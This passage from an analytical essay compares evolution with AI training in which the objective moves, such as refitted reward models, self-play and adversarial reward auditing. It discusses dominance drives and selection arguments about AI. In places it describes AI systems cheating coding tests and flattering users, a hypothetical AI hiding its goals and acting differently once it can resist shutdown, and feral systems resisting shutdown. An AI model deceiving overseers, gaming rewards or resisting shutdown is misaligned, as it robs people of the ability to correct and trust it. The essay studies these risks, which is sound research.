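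1 / (1 + e^(−2(1 − 2p)/β))

If the first policy uses jargon in 90% of its answers, its share in later rounds is:

| Round | Strong penalty (β = 2) | Weak penalty (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 31% | 4% |
| 2 | 59% | 98% |
| 3 | 45% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 98% |

This is negative frequency dependence, since each style loses its appeal as it becomes common. The policy approaches an even mix if the penalty is strong, as the hawks and doves did, but if the penalty is weak it overshoots each time and keeps alternating between styles. Refitting the reward model on all past comparisons would damp the swings, but the model would then reflect readers' average taste over time rather than their current taste.

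Experiments with simulated raters, such as those of Gao, Wolf and Asghari and their colleagues, cannot show whether real readers tire of a style, because the model that stands in for people has fixed preferences.

### Reward models trained against an adversary

Cycles can also arise if an adversary and a reward model train against each other, as in a GAN. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest, with safeguards against cycles, in which the reward model stayed frozen. A "Hacker" policy learned to get high scores from it, while an "Auditor" learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers.

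The Hacker trained against a slowly changing average of past Auditors, which moved only 0.5% of the way to the latest version at each update. The Auditor also practised on stored exploits from earlier in training, so that it would not forget them. Afterwards, the researchers froze the Auditor and used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while they trained a new policy. As a comparison, they refitted the reward model on the Hacker's outputs and trained without the Auditor. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

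| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Refitted reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens (word pieces) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Cheats on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The refitted reward model prevented much of the exploitation, and the Auditor prevented more. In both cases, the new policy trained on a constant objective because the contest had ended before its training began.

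*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar contest in rounds. In each round, the researchers added to the reward model's training data about 1,000 answers that it had overrated, then retrained it from scratch. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, so they stopped. A different attack might still have succeeded, as new attackers did against the repaired versions of KataGo. But reward models hardened in this way seem to help. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with them drifted less from the starting model, and that a language model acting as judge preferred their answers.

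### Moving the target or tracking it

Each refit changes the policy's current objective, but not necessarily the developers' target. When preferences are stable, a good refit brings the objective closer to a fixed target. The experiments mostly support this description, provided that developers keep old comparisons or have some outside check on the answers. When readers' preferences change in response to what they have just read, the target moves too, and even a perfect reward model has to be refitted to keep up.

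However, refitting can only track the choices raters make, which may differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced that mistake.

The frozen reward model is the closest match to the constant objective in the fixed-loss disanalogy. Yet in Hong and colleagues' experiment, the frozen model lowered the policy's accuracy by 16 percentage points. The policy did learn to pursue a constant target, a high score from the reward model, but a high score had stopped being a good sign of a correct answer.

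## Status and dominance drives from competition among peers

In self-play and competing populations, a learner does well by getting ahead of other learners. Humans also evolved in competition with one another, and many people want to outrank others even when it brings them nothing else. Competitive training might therefore give AI systems a similar desire. This lesson from evolution would carry over because the training objective also shifts as competitors change.

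### Social selection

In the early 1980s the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard developed the idea of *social selection*, which results from competition among members of a species for mates, food, allies or anything else that depends on rank. In West-Eberhard's view, sexual selection is one form of it. *Sexual selection is a form of social selection* notes that such competition can favour traits that would otherwise seem to harm survival.

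Suppose that male birds compete in pairs for mates. Each male has 2 offspring anyway, the one that displays for longer each day has 4 more, and every hour of display costs 1. Males that display equally long win half the time. The table gives a male's average number of offspring:

| Hours its rivals display | Displays as long as they do | Displays an hour longer | Does not display |
|---|---|---|---|
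| 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Displaying for one hour is the best choice when no rival displays, but it brings only 1 offspring when rivals display for two hours. As the population displays longer, each male must display longer to compete, and all of them end up with fewer offspring. Once males display for three hours, one that doesn't display at all does as well as one that adds another hour, so display times may collapse and then start rising again.

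As displays grew longer, a bird that wanted to outdo its neighbours would keep up without any change in what it wanted, at least until longer displays did it more harm than good, while a bird that wanted to display for one hour would soon fall behind. A moving standard is therefore one reason selection would favour a desire for relative success. In *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022) build on a model by the biologist Richard Alexander in which a runaway process of this kind shaped humans.

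### Dominance, prestige and drives

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish two ways people gain rank: *dominance*, which rests on force or the threat of it, and *prestige*, which is deference that others give freely. They argue that prestige arose because people learn by copying. Someone who wants to copy the best hunter needs to spend time near him, and flattery and favours help to gain that access. Newcomers can then see whom others defer to and copy that person too. Cheng, in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, adds that prestigious people may supply benefits in return, such as knowledge or help in organising the group.

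This explanation of prestige does not apply well to AI training. When developers copy a strong program's parameters into a weak one, as in population-based training, the weak program does not need the strong one's goodwill. Dominance has a closer counterpart, because programs can threaten or harm one another in many games.

It also matters whether competition produces only competitive behaviour or a drive for rank. A chess program that beats everyone competes at the board but need not seek rank anywhere else. A drive for rank would persist outside the contest in which it developed, and an agent with that drive would give up some other reward to stay ahead, even if being ahead had no further use.

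### The argument that AI did not evolve

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI systems will lack a drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and people tend to associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

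Zador and LeCun use elephants to argue that intelligence alone does not create a drive for dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest males mate with receptive females. This is good evidence for their claim, since both sexes are intelligent. But it also suggests that competition does create the drive, which makes the example less reassuring about AI systems that train by competing.

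An AI system might also seek power without having evolved or competed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Power could also help it achieve those goals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. According to Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, he thinks that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control and need not develop ambitions of their own. Whoever is right, an agent that sought power only as a means would have no reason to seek it when it didn't help, so it would not have a drive for rank in the sense used here.

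### Hendrycks's reply

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems undergo natural selection because they meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Companies and users have different AI systems, developers build new systems from old code, data and designs, and companies copy successful systems and abandon the rest.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" systems, which spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Developers may prefer honest systems, but Hendrycks argues that competition limits their choice, because a company that insists on a safer but weaker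 system loses to its rivals.

Even if this is right, it does not show that AI systems will want to dominate. Hendrycks separates selfishness from the pursuit of power and from self-preservation, since pursuing power or preserving oneself can reduce fitness. Elephants, for example, have evolved to be smaller and less powerful in places without predators, and a worker bee dies when it stings an intruder to protect its relatives. The argument also concerns which systems companies copy, so it applies equally to systems that never encountered another AI in training.

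### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Even ruthless competition to reproduce can favour gentleness if the selector wants it.

On Boudry and Friederich's account, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and replace. Boudry and Friederich add that competition between companies need not favour dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers demand safety and regulators enforce it.

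An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to want to do so. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against the change, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. They don't rule out deception that arises in some other way.

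Domestication can also leave old drives in place. In a blog post also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) points out that dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still struggle when distressed, even after thousands of years of breeding. Those animals inherited their drives from wild ancestors, whereas a newly initialised AI model has no such drives for developers to remove, though it may pick up something similar from human writing.

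Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that "go feral". If systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, natural selection could favour aggression and resistance to being switched off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. But they think that even then, highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

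Boudry and Friederich argue convincingly against Hendrycks that whether selection favours dominance depends on what people select for. But they also mention dogs that people bred to fight, and a developer who keeps whichever program wins the most contests is more like a breeder of fighting dogs than a breeder of spaniels. The developer controls reproduction completely but still selects for whatever wins, so human control alone does not determine what competitive training produces.

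### What competitive training adds

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes two ways an AI system could acquire an undesirable disposition, such as vengefulness or spite. It could learn the disposition from human writing and feedback, or competition with other systems could select for it. Hammond and colleagues consider the second plausible when developers select systems by their performance relative to others, or when the systems have opposed objectives.

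Rewarding relative performance can change which choices an agent learns to make. Suppose an agent can either take 10 points and leave a peer with 10, or take 8 and leave the peer with 2. If its reward is its own points, the first option is better. If its reward is its lead over the peer, the first option is worth 0 and the second 6, so training teaches it to give up 2 points to reduce the peer's score by 8, which biologists would call spite.

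However, the same competitive selection process can lead to different results depending on the model it starts from. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which language models played a repeated game that gave each player an incentive to exploit the others. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4's cooperation started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini's was often below 60%.

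### Dominance hierarchies without a reward for rank

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether agents would form a pecking order if nothing rewarded them for rank as such. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents on a version of the Hawk-Dove game. In each round they paired the agents at random. An agent saw only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5, and chose hawk or dove:

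| Payoff to | when it meets a hawk | when it meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Dove | −2 | 0 |

An agent does better by playing dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove. Each pair therefore has two stable arrangements, in which one agent always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. In nearly all populations, the agents settled into such relationships and formed a hierarchy.

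The payoffs explain why this is attractive. If the agents could not tell one another apart and all played the same mix, they would settle at hawk 5 times in 13 and lose 0.77 points per game on average. In a strict hierarchy, an agent's average depends on how many of the other five it dominates:

| Agents it dominates | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
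| 0 | −2.0 |

Every agent except the lowest-ranked does better than in the mix, because no one loses points in fights. The lowest-ranked agent does worse, but it cannot improve its position alone, since it would lose 10 points instead of 2 by playing hawk against an established hawk.

Which agent ranked highest was arbitrary. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. If each pair had settled its relationship by an independent coin toss, about 98% of the hierarchies would have contained a cycle. How an agent treated one opponent must therefore have been linked to how it treated the others. Perhaps success against one opponent made an agent bolder in general, as is known to happen in animals.

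Rachum and colleagues then added noise to the numbers the agents saw. The less reliably agents could identify their opponents, the weaker the dominance relationships became. This is strong evidence that recognition causes hierarchies in this game, because nothing else changed.

The hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. When the researchers put two trained agents together with four untrained ones, the newcomers tended to adopt the relationships of the agents they had replaced, with a median match of 80% compared with about 50% expected by chance. The newcomers may have learned caution or boldness from the trained agents and then behaved the same way towards one another.

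The experiment shows that dominance *behaviour* can arise without evolution or a built-in taste for rank, so Zador and LeCun's argument does not rule it out. But the experiment does not show that the agents had a drive to dominate, because a higher rank always brings more points in this game and the agents never had to choose between the two. The same training also taught the lowest-ranked agents to give way to everyone, which is hard to describe as a general desire to dominate.

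### Status labels and language models

A more recent experiment found something that looks similar in language models. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted a 1972 study in which American airmen judged patterns with a partner they believed had a different military rank. Barkett had two language models rate how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

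In some trials, Barkett told one model that it was the senior expert and team leader and the other that it was a junior trainee. There were about 500 trials for each combination:

| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37% | 78% |
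| GPT-4.1-nano and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77% | 74% |

Between identical models, the labels produced a gap of 35 percentage points. The model labeled senior deferred less and the one labeled junior deferred more, by similar amounts. When the labels contradicted the models' actual abilities, they had almost no effect. Barkett suggests that the models have some sense of their relative ability, but with equal labels the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one. Both rates may be high because different models start with different ratings more often than two copies of the same model do, and so have more to revise.

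These results are weak evidence about competitive training, because Barkett did not train the models. Neither model could win anything, and each pair met only once. Barkett also came close to telling the models what to do, by stating in the instructions that the senior expert's judgement should carry more weight. In a pilot study that described only credentials and experience, the gap was just 6 points and could have been due to chance. Barkett therefore attributes the main result largely to following instructions, together with patterns learned from human writing. The agents in Rachum and colleagues' game, by contrast, did not learn from human writing and formed hierarchies because of the rewards they received.

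The same caution applies to *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), which had language models debate one another. When the prompt put them under competitive pressure, they boasted more and became more aggressive and inflammatory. They hardly seemed competitive without that pressure, and a drive for rank should not depend so heavily on an instruction to compete.

### From winning contests to wanting rank

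Competitive training could produce anything from a set of tricks for one game to a general desire to be ahead of others. Several features of training probably affect which it produces.

A *zero-sum reward*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, encourages an agent to harm its opponents but doesn't by itself give agents a reason to form a pecking order. Deference is useful only if a fight would be bad for both sides, as when two hawks meet in the hawk-dove game, and in a zero-sum game no outcome is worse for both sides than another. A chess program gains nothing by giving up a piece to a higher-rated opponent. Zero-sum training is therefore more likely to teach an agent to beat others than to seek deference from them. Ranking agents against their peers in games where fights harm both sides might encourage both behaviors.

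Repeated encounters make a reputation valuable. A fight that does an agent more harm than good today may still benefit it if its opponent gives way in later meetings. Individuals must also be able to recognise one another, or a reputation is useless. In most self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, so it has no lasting peers to rank.

These conditions could still produce narrow habits, such as always playing hawk against agent 3. A general drive becomes more useful when high rank brings benefits in many different activities, as it did for human ancestors who competed for food, mates and allies. An agent that trained with the same peers on hundreds of varied tasks, and received more reward whenever it ranked higher, could do well with the single rule of seeking higher rank.

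Training might not find that rule. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related case, caring about friends, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that evolution strongly favoured simple solutions because it had to build a whole brain from a small genome, about 750 megabytes in humans. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simple way to make them seem like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store huge numbers of separate patterns, so it has less need for such shortcuts.

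Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue that AI systems will not acquire human kindness, but the reasoning applies equally to the human desire for status. A large network could learn thousands of ways to win without acquiring a drive for rank itself. The argument is only suggestive, because gradient descent is also somewhat biased toward simple solutions, and Rachum and colleagues' agents seemed to carry habits over from one opponent to another.

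A test like the maze with blue doors and red objects is missing. As long as higher rank always brings more reward, an agent whose goal is rank looks like one whose goal is reward. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to separate rank from reward after training.

Researchers could train two groups of agents on the same varied games, with the same recognisable peers, rewarding agents in one group for their own points and agents in the other for their lead over their peers. Both groups would then play an unfamiliar game in which only their own points counted, choosing between options such as 10 points for each player, or 8 for themselves and 2 for the other player. If the second group kept giving up points to stay ahead, even after further training that rewarded only their own points, those agents would have something close to a drive. *neuralFOMO* (2025) gives eight language models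 similar choices after telling them whether they are ahead of or behind a peer, but it uses existing models instead of training them to compete.

Experimenters could also let selection act on the agents' inner rewards, as in Capture the Flag, and include a small reward for outranking others among those rewards. If that reward grew over the generations, it would be the closest parallel yet to how humans may have acquired a taste for status. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still largely unknown whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict, and whether such effects survive later training or carry over to new tasks.

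## Whether the difference survives when the training objective moves

The fixed-loss disanalogy was originally drawn between evolution and the training of an image classifier. Participants in two online exchanges then tested it on programs that learn Go and chess, whose opponents change during training.

### Go tactics and bacterial toxins

The first exchange took place under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, the 2023 post in which Sotala made the objection. The commenter leogao agreed that evolution has no single constant target and that this distinguishes it from supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples. But leogao saw no important difference between evolution and reinforcement learning with several learners. Early in training, a Go program might win with a tactic that works only on weak networks. Once the other programs learn the defence, the tactic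 stops earning a reward.

Sotala replied that the Go program is still rewarded for winning and only its tactics change. In toxin-producing bacteria, by contrast, selection first favors making a toxin and its antidote, and later favors making neither. To Sotala, this is more like rewarding a Go program for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, and then for winning again.

This reply compares a scoring rule with a favoured trait. Winning corresponds to a bacterium leaving surviving descendants, and selection never starts to favour cells that leave fewer. Making a toxin corresponds to using a tactic, which can go in and out of favour while the rule for winning stays the same.

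Take an invented game in which a program can play plainly, try a trick, or waste a move on guarding against the trick. These are its chances of winning:

| Program's strategy | Against plain play | Against the trick | Against a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain play | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| Trick | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Guard | 45% | 60% | 50% |

If a share t of the opponents use the trick, guarding instead of playing plainly changes the program's chances by

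30t − 5(1 − t) percentage points

which is positive only if more than one opponent in seven uses the trick. When most programs play plainly, the trick spreads. Guarding then becomes worthwhile, and as it spreads, the trick stops working. The guard is now a wasted move, so training removes it, and the trick works again. A win counts 1 throughout, yet the guard comes and goes as the antidote does in the bacteria.

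Sotala's second argument does not depend on reversals. A Go program's rewards consistently push it towards one goal, a board on which it has won, whereas selection gave humans many desires, some only indirectly connected with having children. Leogao doubted that the program has such a goal and expected it to have many separate drives for different situations. Sotala agreed, but thought the rewards would still shape all of those drives towards victory.

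Natural selection shapes an animal's drives towards producing offspring that survive, in much the same sense. But the goals differ in how easily the learner can represent them. A Go program can count territory to determine whether it has won, but hardly any animal can work out how common its genes will be in later generations.

Another commenter on Sotala's post questioned whether the target of selection changes. When animals move from a cold place to a warm one, selection starts to favour short fur instead of long, but it has favoured the rule "long fur if cold, short fur otherwise" all along, and some animals follow such a rule. One could in principle write fitness out as a huge list of rules like this, which selection would always favour. No organism has the whole list, because unused genes decay and added complexity can be a burden. A dragonfly with a brain large enough to understand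 genetic fitness, for example, could not live as dragonflies do.

The commenter concluded that evolution could select only for particular traits, not for fitness itself, and that developers have the same problem. Reinforcement learning for human values will produce whatever most simply matches those values on the training data. If this is right, limited capacity explains why humans do not pursue fitness, and keeping the reward constant would not remove the problem.

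### Evolution without a landscape

Fowler, who gave the earlier example of readers tiring of jargon, explained the difference with slopes. A ball on a mountainside rolls downhill, and its height shows how far it has got. In a theme-park river that underwater fans drive around a level loop, a ball drifts in circles forever, and no set of heights could make every part of the loop run downhill. Physicists call a force *conservative* if it comes from a landscape like the mountainside. Fowler argued that evolution is not conservative, citing the side-blotched lizards. The lizards are a doubtful example, but rock-paper-scissors illustrates the same point.

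Some AI training has no landscape either. Suppose two numbers, x and y, move uphill on some function h(x, y), with x moving at speed ∂h/∂x and y at speed ∂h/∂y. The speed of x must then change with y at the same rate as the speed of y changes with x, because both rates equal ∂²h/∂x∂y. In the two-number game that resembles a GAN, one player changes x to lower xy and the other changes y to raise it, so x moves at speed −y and y at speed x. These rates are −1 and +1, so no such h exists. Training on a single fixed loss does have a landscape, since the loss gives the height at each point.

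Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, replied to Fowler that any two things differ in countless ways, and that a difference matters only if it undermines the point someone is using the comparison to make. He then asked whether AlphaZero's training counts as optimisation, since its opponent changes at every step of self-play and the best way to play changes too. If one can say that AlphaZero's objective is always checkmate, one can equally say that evolution's objective is always inclusive genetic fitness. AlphaZero did improve instead of cycling through strategies, but Byrnes regarded this as an interesting observation about chess and not something the method guarantees.

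Fowler conceded that AlphaZero's training must count as optimisation under any reasonable definition, and that similar training on a variant game could get stuck in a loop. Fowler wrote that the example had made the original argument much weaker.

Fowler still defended one difference. AlphaZero's software contains the conditions for checkmate, so a programmer can find and change them. Someone could also change which organisms evolve by altering their environment, but nature contains no comparable statement of fitness.

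This difference is real, but it concerns what developers can do, not how a learner responds. Byrnes illustrated the point with a line of code that replaces y with

y × (1.5 − xy²/2)

With x = 4 and a starting value of 0.4, repeating this line gives 0.472, 0.498 and then 0.49998, which approaches 1/√4. The line minimises the gap between x and 1/y² without explicitly calculating it. A program that calculated the gap and then made the same changes to y would get the same results.

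Explicit rules are also less common in AI training than the chess example suggests. Fowler noted that training on human feedback doesn't state its target internally either. Developers can inspect the reward model, but they can't inspect the standard each rater applies.

### Six processes compared

The table compares evolution with five kinds of AI training. An "outside anchor" is something that does not adapt to the learners and can be used to check their progress.

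| Process | Is the scoring rule constant? | Does the current objective move? | Can favoured traits reverse? | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution among rivals | Yes, if surviving offspring count as the rule | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Physical conditions, which also change |
| Supervised learning on fixed data | Yes | No | Yes, but not in an endless cycle | Correct labels |
| Self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes, repeatedly in cyclic games | Rules of the game, though a win is relative to the opponent |
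| GANs | Yes | Yes | Yes, repeatedly if training circles | Real examples |
| Red-teaming with a learning attacker | Usually | Yes | Yes, if old attacks return | Validity checks and tests on harmless requests |
| Refitted reward models | No, since each refit changes the scores | Yes | Yes, repeatedly if refits overshoot | Raters' preferences, if these are stable |

Supervised learning differs from the rest because it cannot cycle endlessly, not because favoured traits never reverse. A classifier may first learn to associate snow with dogs and then unlearn it. But if every step lowers the same loss, the classifier can never return to an earlier state, where the loss was higher. (Random batches and overly large steps can disturb this.)

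The anchors vary in strength. Quintin Pope, a critic of reasoning from evolution to AI, calls the rules of a board game an infallible judge because they always determine which of two players won. A win may still show only that the opponent was worse. Proofs can be checked with similar reliability. Pope points out that scientific theories, engineering designs and military strategies have no check that reliable, and he expects scores in most subjects to eventually diverge from real quality.

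A refitted reward model's accuracy is only a proxy for a proxy. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that developers train reward models to predict people's choices, not to produce a good policy.

Evolution is more anchored to reality than the fixed-loss disanalogy implies. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats death, bankruptcy and reproductive fitness as slow tests against reality that keep faster kinds of learning in check. For example, an animal that learns bad habits from its neighbours still has to find food to survive.

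### Whether a constant objective would make a difference

These comparisons matter to AI safety only if the argument from evolution depends on a constant objective. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a 2024 discussion, raised the same question. The participant tailcalled pointed out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, and others asked how this affected the claim that humans do not care about genetic fitness.

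Leogao thinks the argument requires only that training produces *abstract drives*, not that the objective is single or constant. Some drives, such as the one behind breathing, are hardly distinct from the behaviour itself. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, barely specify what a person does. For most of human history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people with the same drives learned to manufacture vaccines, set up international organisations and wiped out smallpox.

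An AI system's behaviour could change suddenly even if its goals stayed the same. Suppose a system wants something useless to people but pleases them because they would otherwise switch it off. It looks friendly throughout training. If it later becomes able to stop people from switching it off, it will act very differently. This could happen whether or not the reward changed during training.

Sotala replied that people use the argument from evolution in two forms. In the weak form, a drive keeps operating after circumstances change, whatever it originally achieved, so an AI trained to do X in one setting may not do X in another. Sotala accepts this form and does not think a moving objective affects it. The strong form adds that humans now behave in ways unrelated to what evolution selected them for, so developers should expect an AI's behaviour to lose all resemblance to X. Sotala thinks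 the strong form does require evolution to have selected consistently for one thing. Otherwise, the gap between human behaviour and genetic fitness could mean that fitness was never the target.

Leogao answered that the weak form is the whole argument and is enough to cause concern. But the weak form includes no estimate of how far an AI's behaviour will depart from X, so it cannot support the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

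The strong form needs evidence about distance, which the two sides measure differently. Sotala imagined telling people in the distant past about a group who used powerful magic to destroy a disease forever. The listeners might wonder why the group shared the cure with strangers, but they would understand the motive and perhaps celebrate. Another commenter measured distance in offspring, noting that some sperm donors have hundreds of children with little effort, about a hundred times as many as most men, yet very few men try to donate. Sotala replied that evolution could not have selected for donating to sperm banks before they existed.

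Both observations can be true, because human motives may have changed little while their connection to reproduction has weakened greatly. The sperm donors show that a scoring rule can stay the same for millions of years without producing a strong desire for what it counts. They also suggest why developers should worry more about the second distance, since an AI with understandable motives could still do little of what its developers wanted.

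A constant reward is not enough to support Sotala's more hopeful inference that an AI trained for one thing throughout is more likely than humans to keep doing it. Even if the reward never changes, the learner in the maze with only red doors may end up heading for red things.

A moving objective could even help a system learn the intended goal. Suppose the doors are red in the first 1,000 mazes. In the next 1,000, the doors are blue and other objects are red, and the colours keep alternating in this way. Always heading for red things earns an average reward of 0.5, while always heading for doors earns 1. If the learner can recognise doors, the changes favour the policy its developers intended. But if colours are much easier to learn than shapes, it may learn to head for red things, then blue things, then red things again. The outcome depends on how quickly the mazes change and on what the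 learner can represent, so whether the objective stays constant predicts little by itself about what a trained system will pursue.

### Reward as the strength of an update

One commenter on Sotala's post carried the argument about fitness over to AI, saying that reward, too, only measures the strength of an update and is not the thing that training selects for. In REINFORCE, the simple method that raises the probability of well-rewarded actions, each action a changes the parameters by

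Δθ = ε r(a) ∇log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of the action, r(a) its reward, ε the learning rate, and ∇ the slope with respect to the parameters. Doubling the reward has the same effect on this step as doubling the learning rate, and a reward of zero leaves the parameters unchanged. The parameters can only move in directions given by the learner's own actions.

The commenter therefore recommends looking at which actions training has reinforced. In one experiment, a simulated mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. It was repeating what had earned it rewards, although this looks like a failure if the objective was cheese. The commenter also cites experiments in which programs learned safe and effective behaviour from recorded actions even though the reward labels were wrong.

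Those recordings may already have contained good behaviour, so they are weak evidence about programs that have to discover how to act. And although reward sets the size of each step, the average step has a definite direction. Since π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a), averaging over the actions gives

ε Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = ε ∇ Σₐ π(a) r(a)

which is the slope of the expected reward. Training therefore does have a current objective. In self-play, r(a) also depends on the present opponents, so the slope changes with them. Fitness plays the same part in the replicator equation.

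The commenter's view rules out inferring directly from "training raises X" that "the trained system wants X". That inference fails for both evolution and AI, whether or not X changes over time. The view also gives developers a practical reason to examine which situations come up in training. KataGo's rule for winning never changed, but its training games rarely contained the large rings of stones that later defeated it.

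### Differences that do not depend on a moving target

The fixed-loss disanalogy is only one reason to distrust the argument from evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasises that evolution has two levels. Animals learn through billions of steps during their lives and lose what they learned when they die, and differences in reproduction then slightly change the traits of the next generation. Pope argues that people who use contraception are therefore new learners in a new environment, rather than a finished system moved into one. Evolution also cannot correct an individual that starts to learn the wrong thing, whereas developers can correct a model at any point in training.

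These differences apply to most but not all current training. The Capture the Flag experiment also had two levels, because the programs learned from internal rewards and selection acted on those rewards.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished draft, argues that training is unlikely to build an optimisation procedure inside a standard language model. Such a procedure has to generate and compare options repeatedly. Genes can build structures that operate repeatedly, such as the brain circuits that learn from reward, but a standard language model uses each weight only once while it computes the next piece of text. However, a model that reasons in writing runs the whole network again for every piece of text and can read what it has already written, so it could compare options over many passes. The draft's objection is therefore weaker for models of this kind.

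### How much of a frontier model's training moves

The most advanced language models are trained in several stages, which differ in how much the objective moves. In the first stage, which fits the fixed-loss description well, the model learns to predict text. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. Raising p from 25% to 50% always lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. Developers may change the mixture of texts partway through, but the texts do not adapt to the model.

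Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can also have a fixed objective. The model's attempts change as it learns, but its expected reward on a fixed set of problems remains the same function of its parameters. If developers replace problems with harder ones once the model can solve them, the objective starts to depend on the model's progress, as it does when a model sets its own problems.

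The objective in training on human preferences moves only if developers refit the reward model. Asghari and colleagues refit theirs almost continually in their 2026 experiment, but with a much smaller model than the leading models.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside the models defending against it, so training with a moving objective has already been done at a large scale. But GPT-5.6 faced an attacker that had stopped learning. The objective moves again between releases, because developers respond to the last model's weaknesses with new attacks, data and rewards.

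The leading companies do not publish enough for outsiders to work out how much of training has a fixed objective and how much has a moving one. Text prediction, which supplies most of a model's knowledge, has a fixed loss function. The later stages, which teach the model how to treat users and attackers, are more likely to have a moving objective. Since the argument from evolution is about what AI systems will come to want, these later stages probably matter more to it than their share of computing power would suggest.

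### Which versions of the disanalogy hold

The claim that AI training, unlike evolution, has a fixed loss is true of supervised learning but not of AI training in general. Sotala's narrower version, that only evolution selects for opposite traits in turn, is false in any sufficiently cyclic game. Fowler's claim about landscapes fails for the same reason once two or more learners train against each other, as Fowler largely accepted.

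Two other differences between evolution and AI training remain when the training objective moves. Developers can usually read and edit at least part of what they reward, and they can often tie a moving objective to something fixed, such as a proof checker or a set of real photographs. No one did either for evolving humans. Both help developers who know what they want to reward, but neither makes a model adopt the reward as its own goal.

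Sotala's criticism of the strong argument also partly holds. If selection on human ancestors kept changing, human history cannot show how far a system drifts from a target its trainers held constant. That drift could still be large, though, and the criticism is less reassuring about systems whose own training objective moved.
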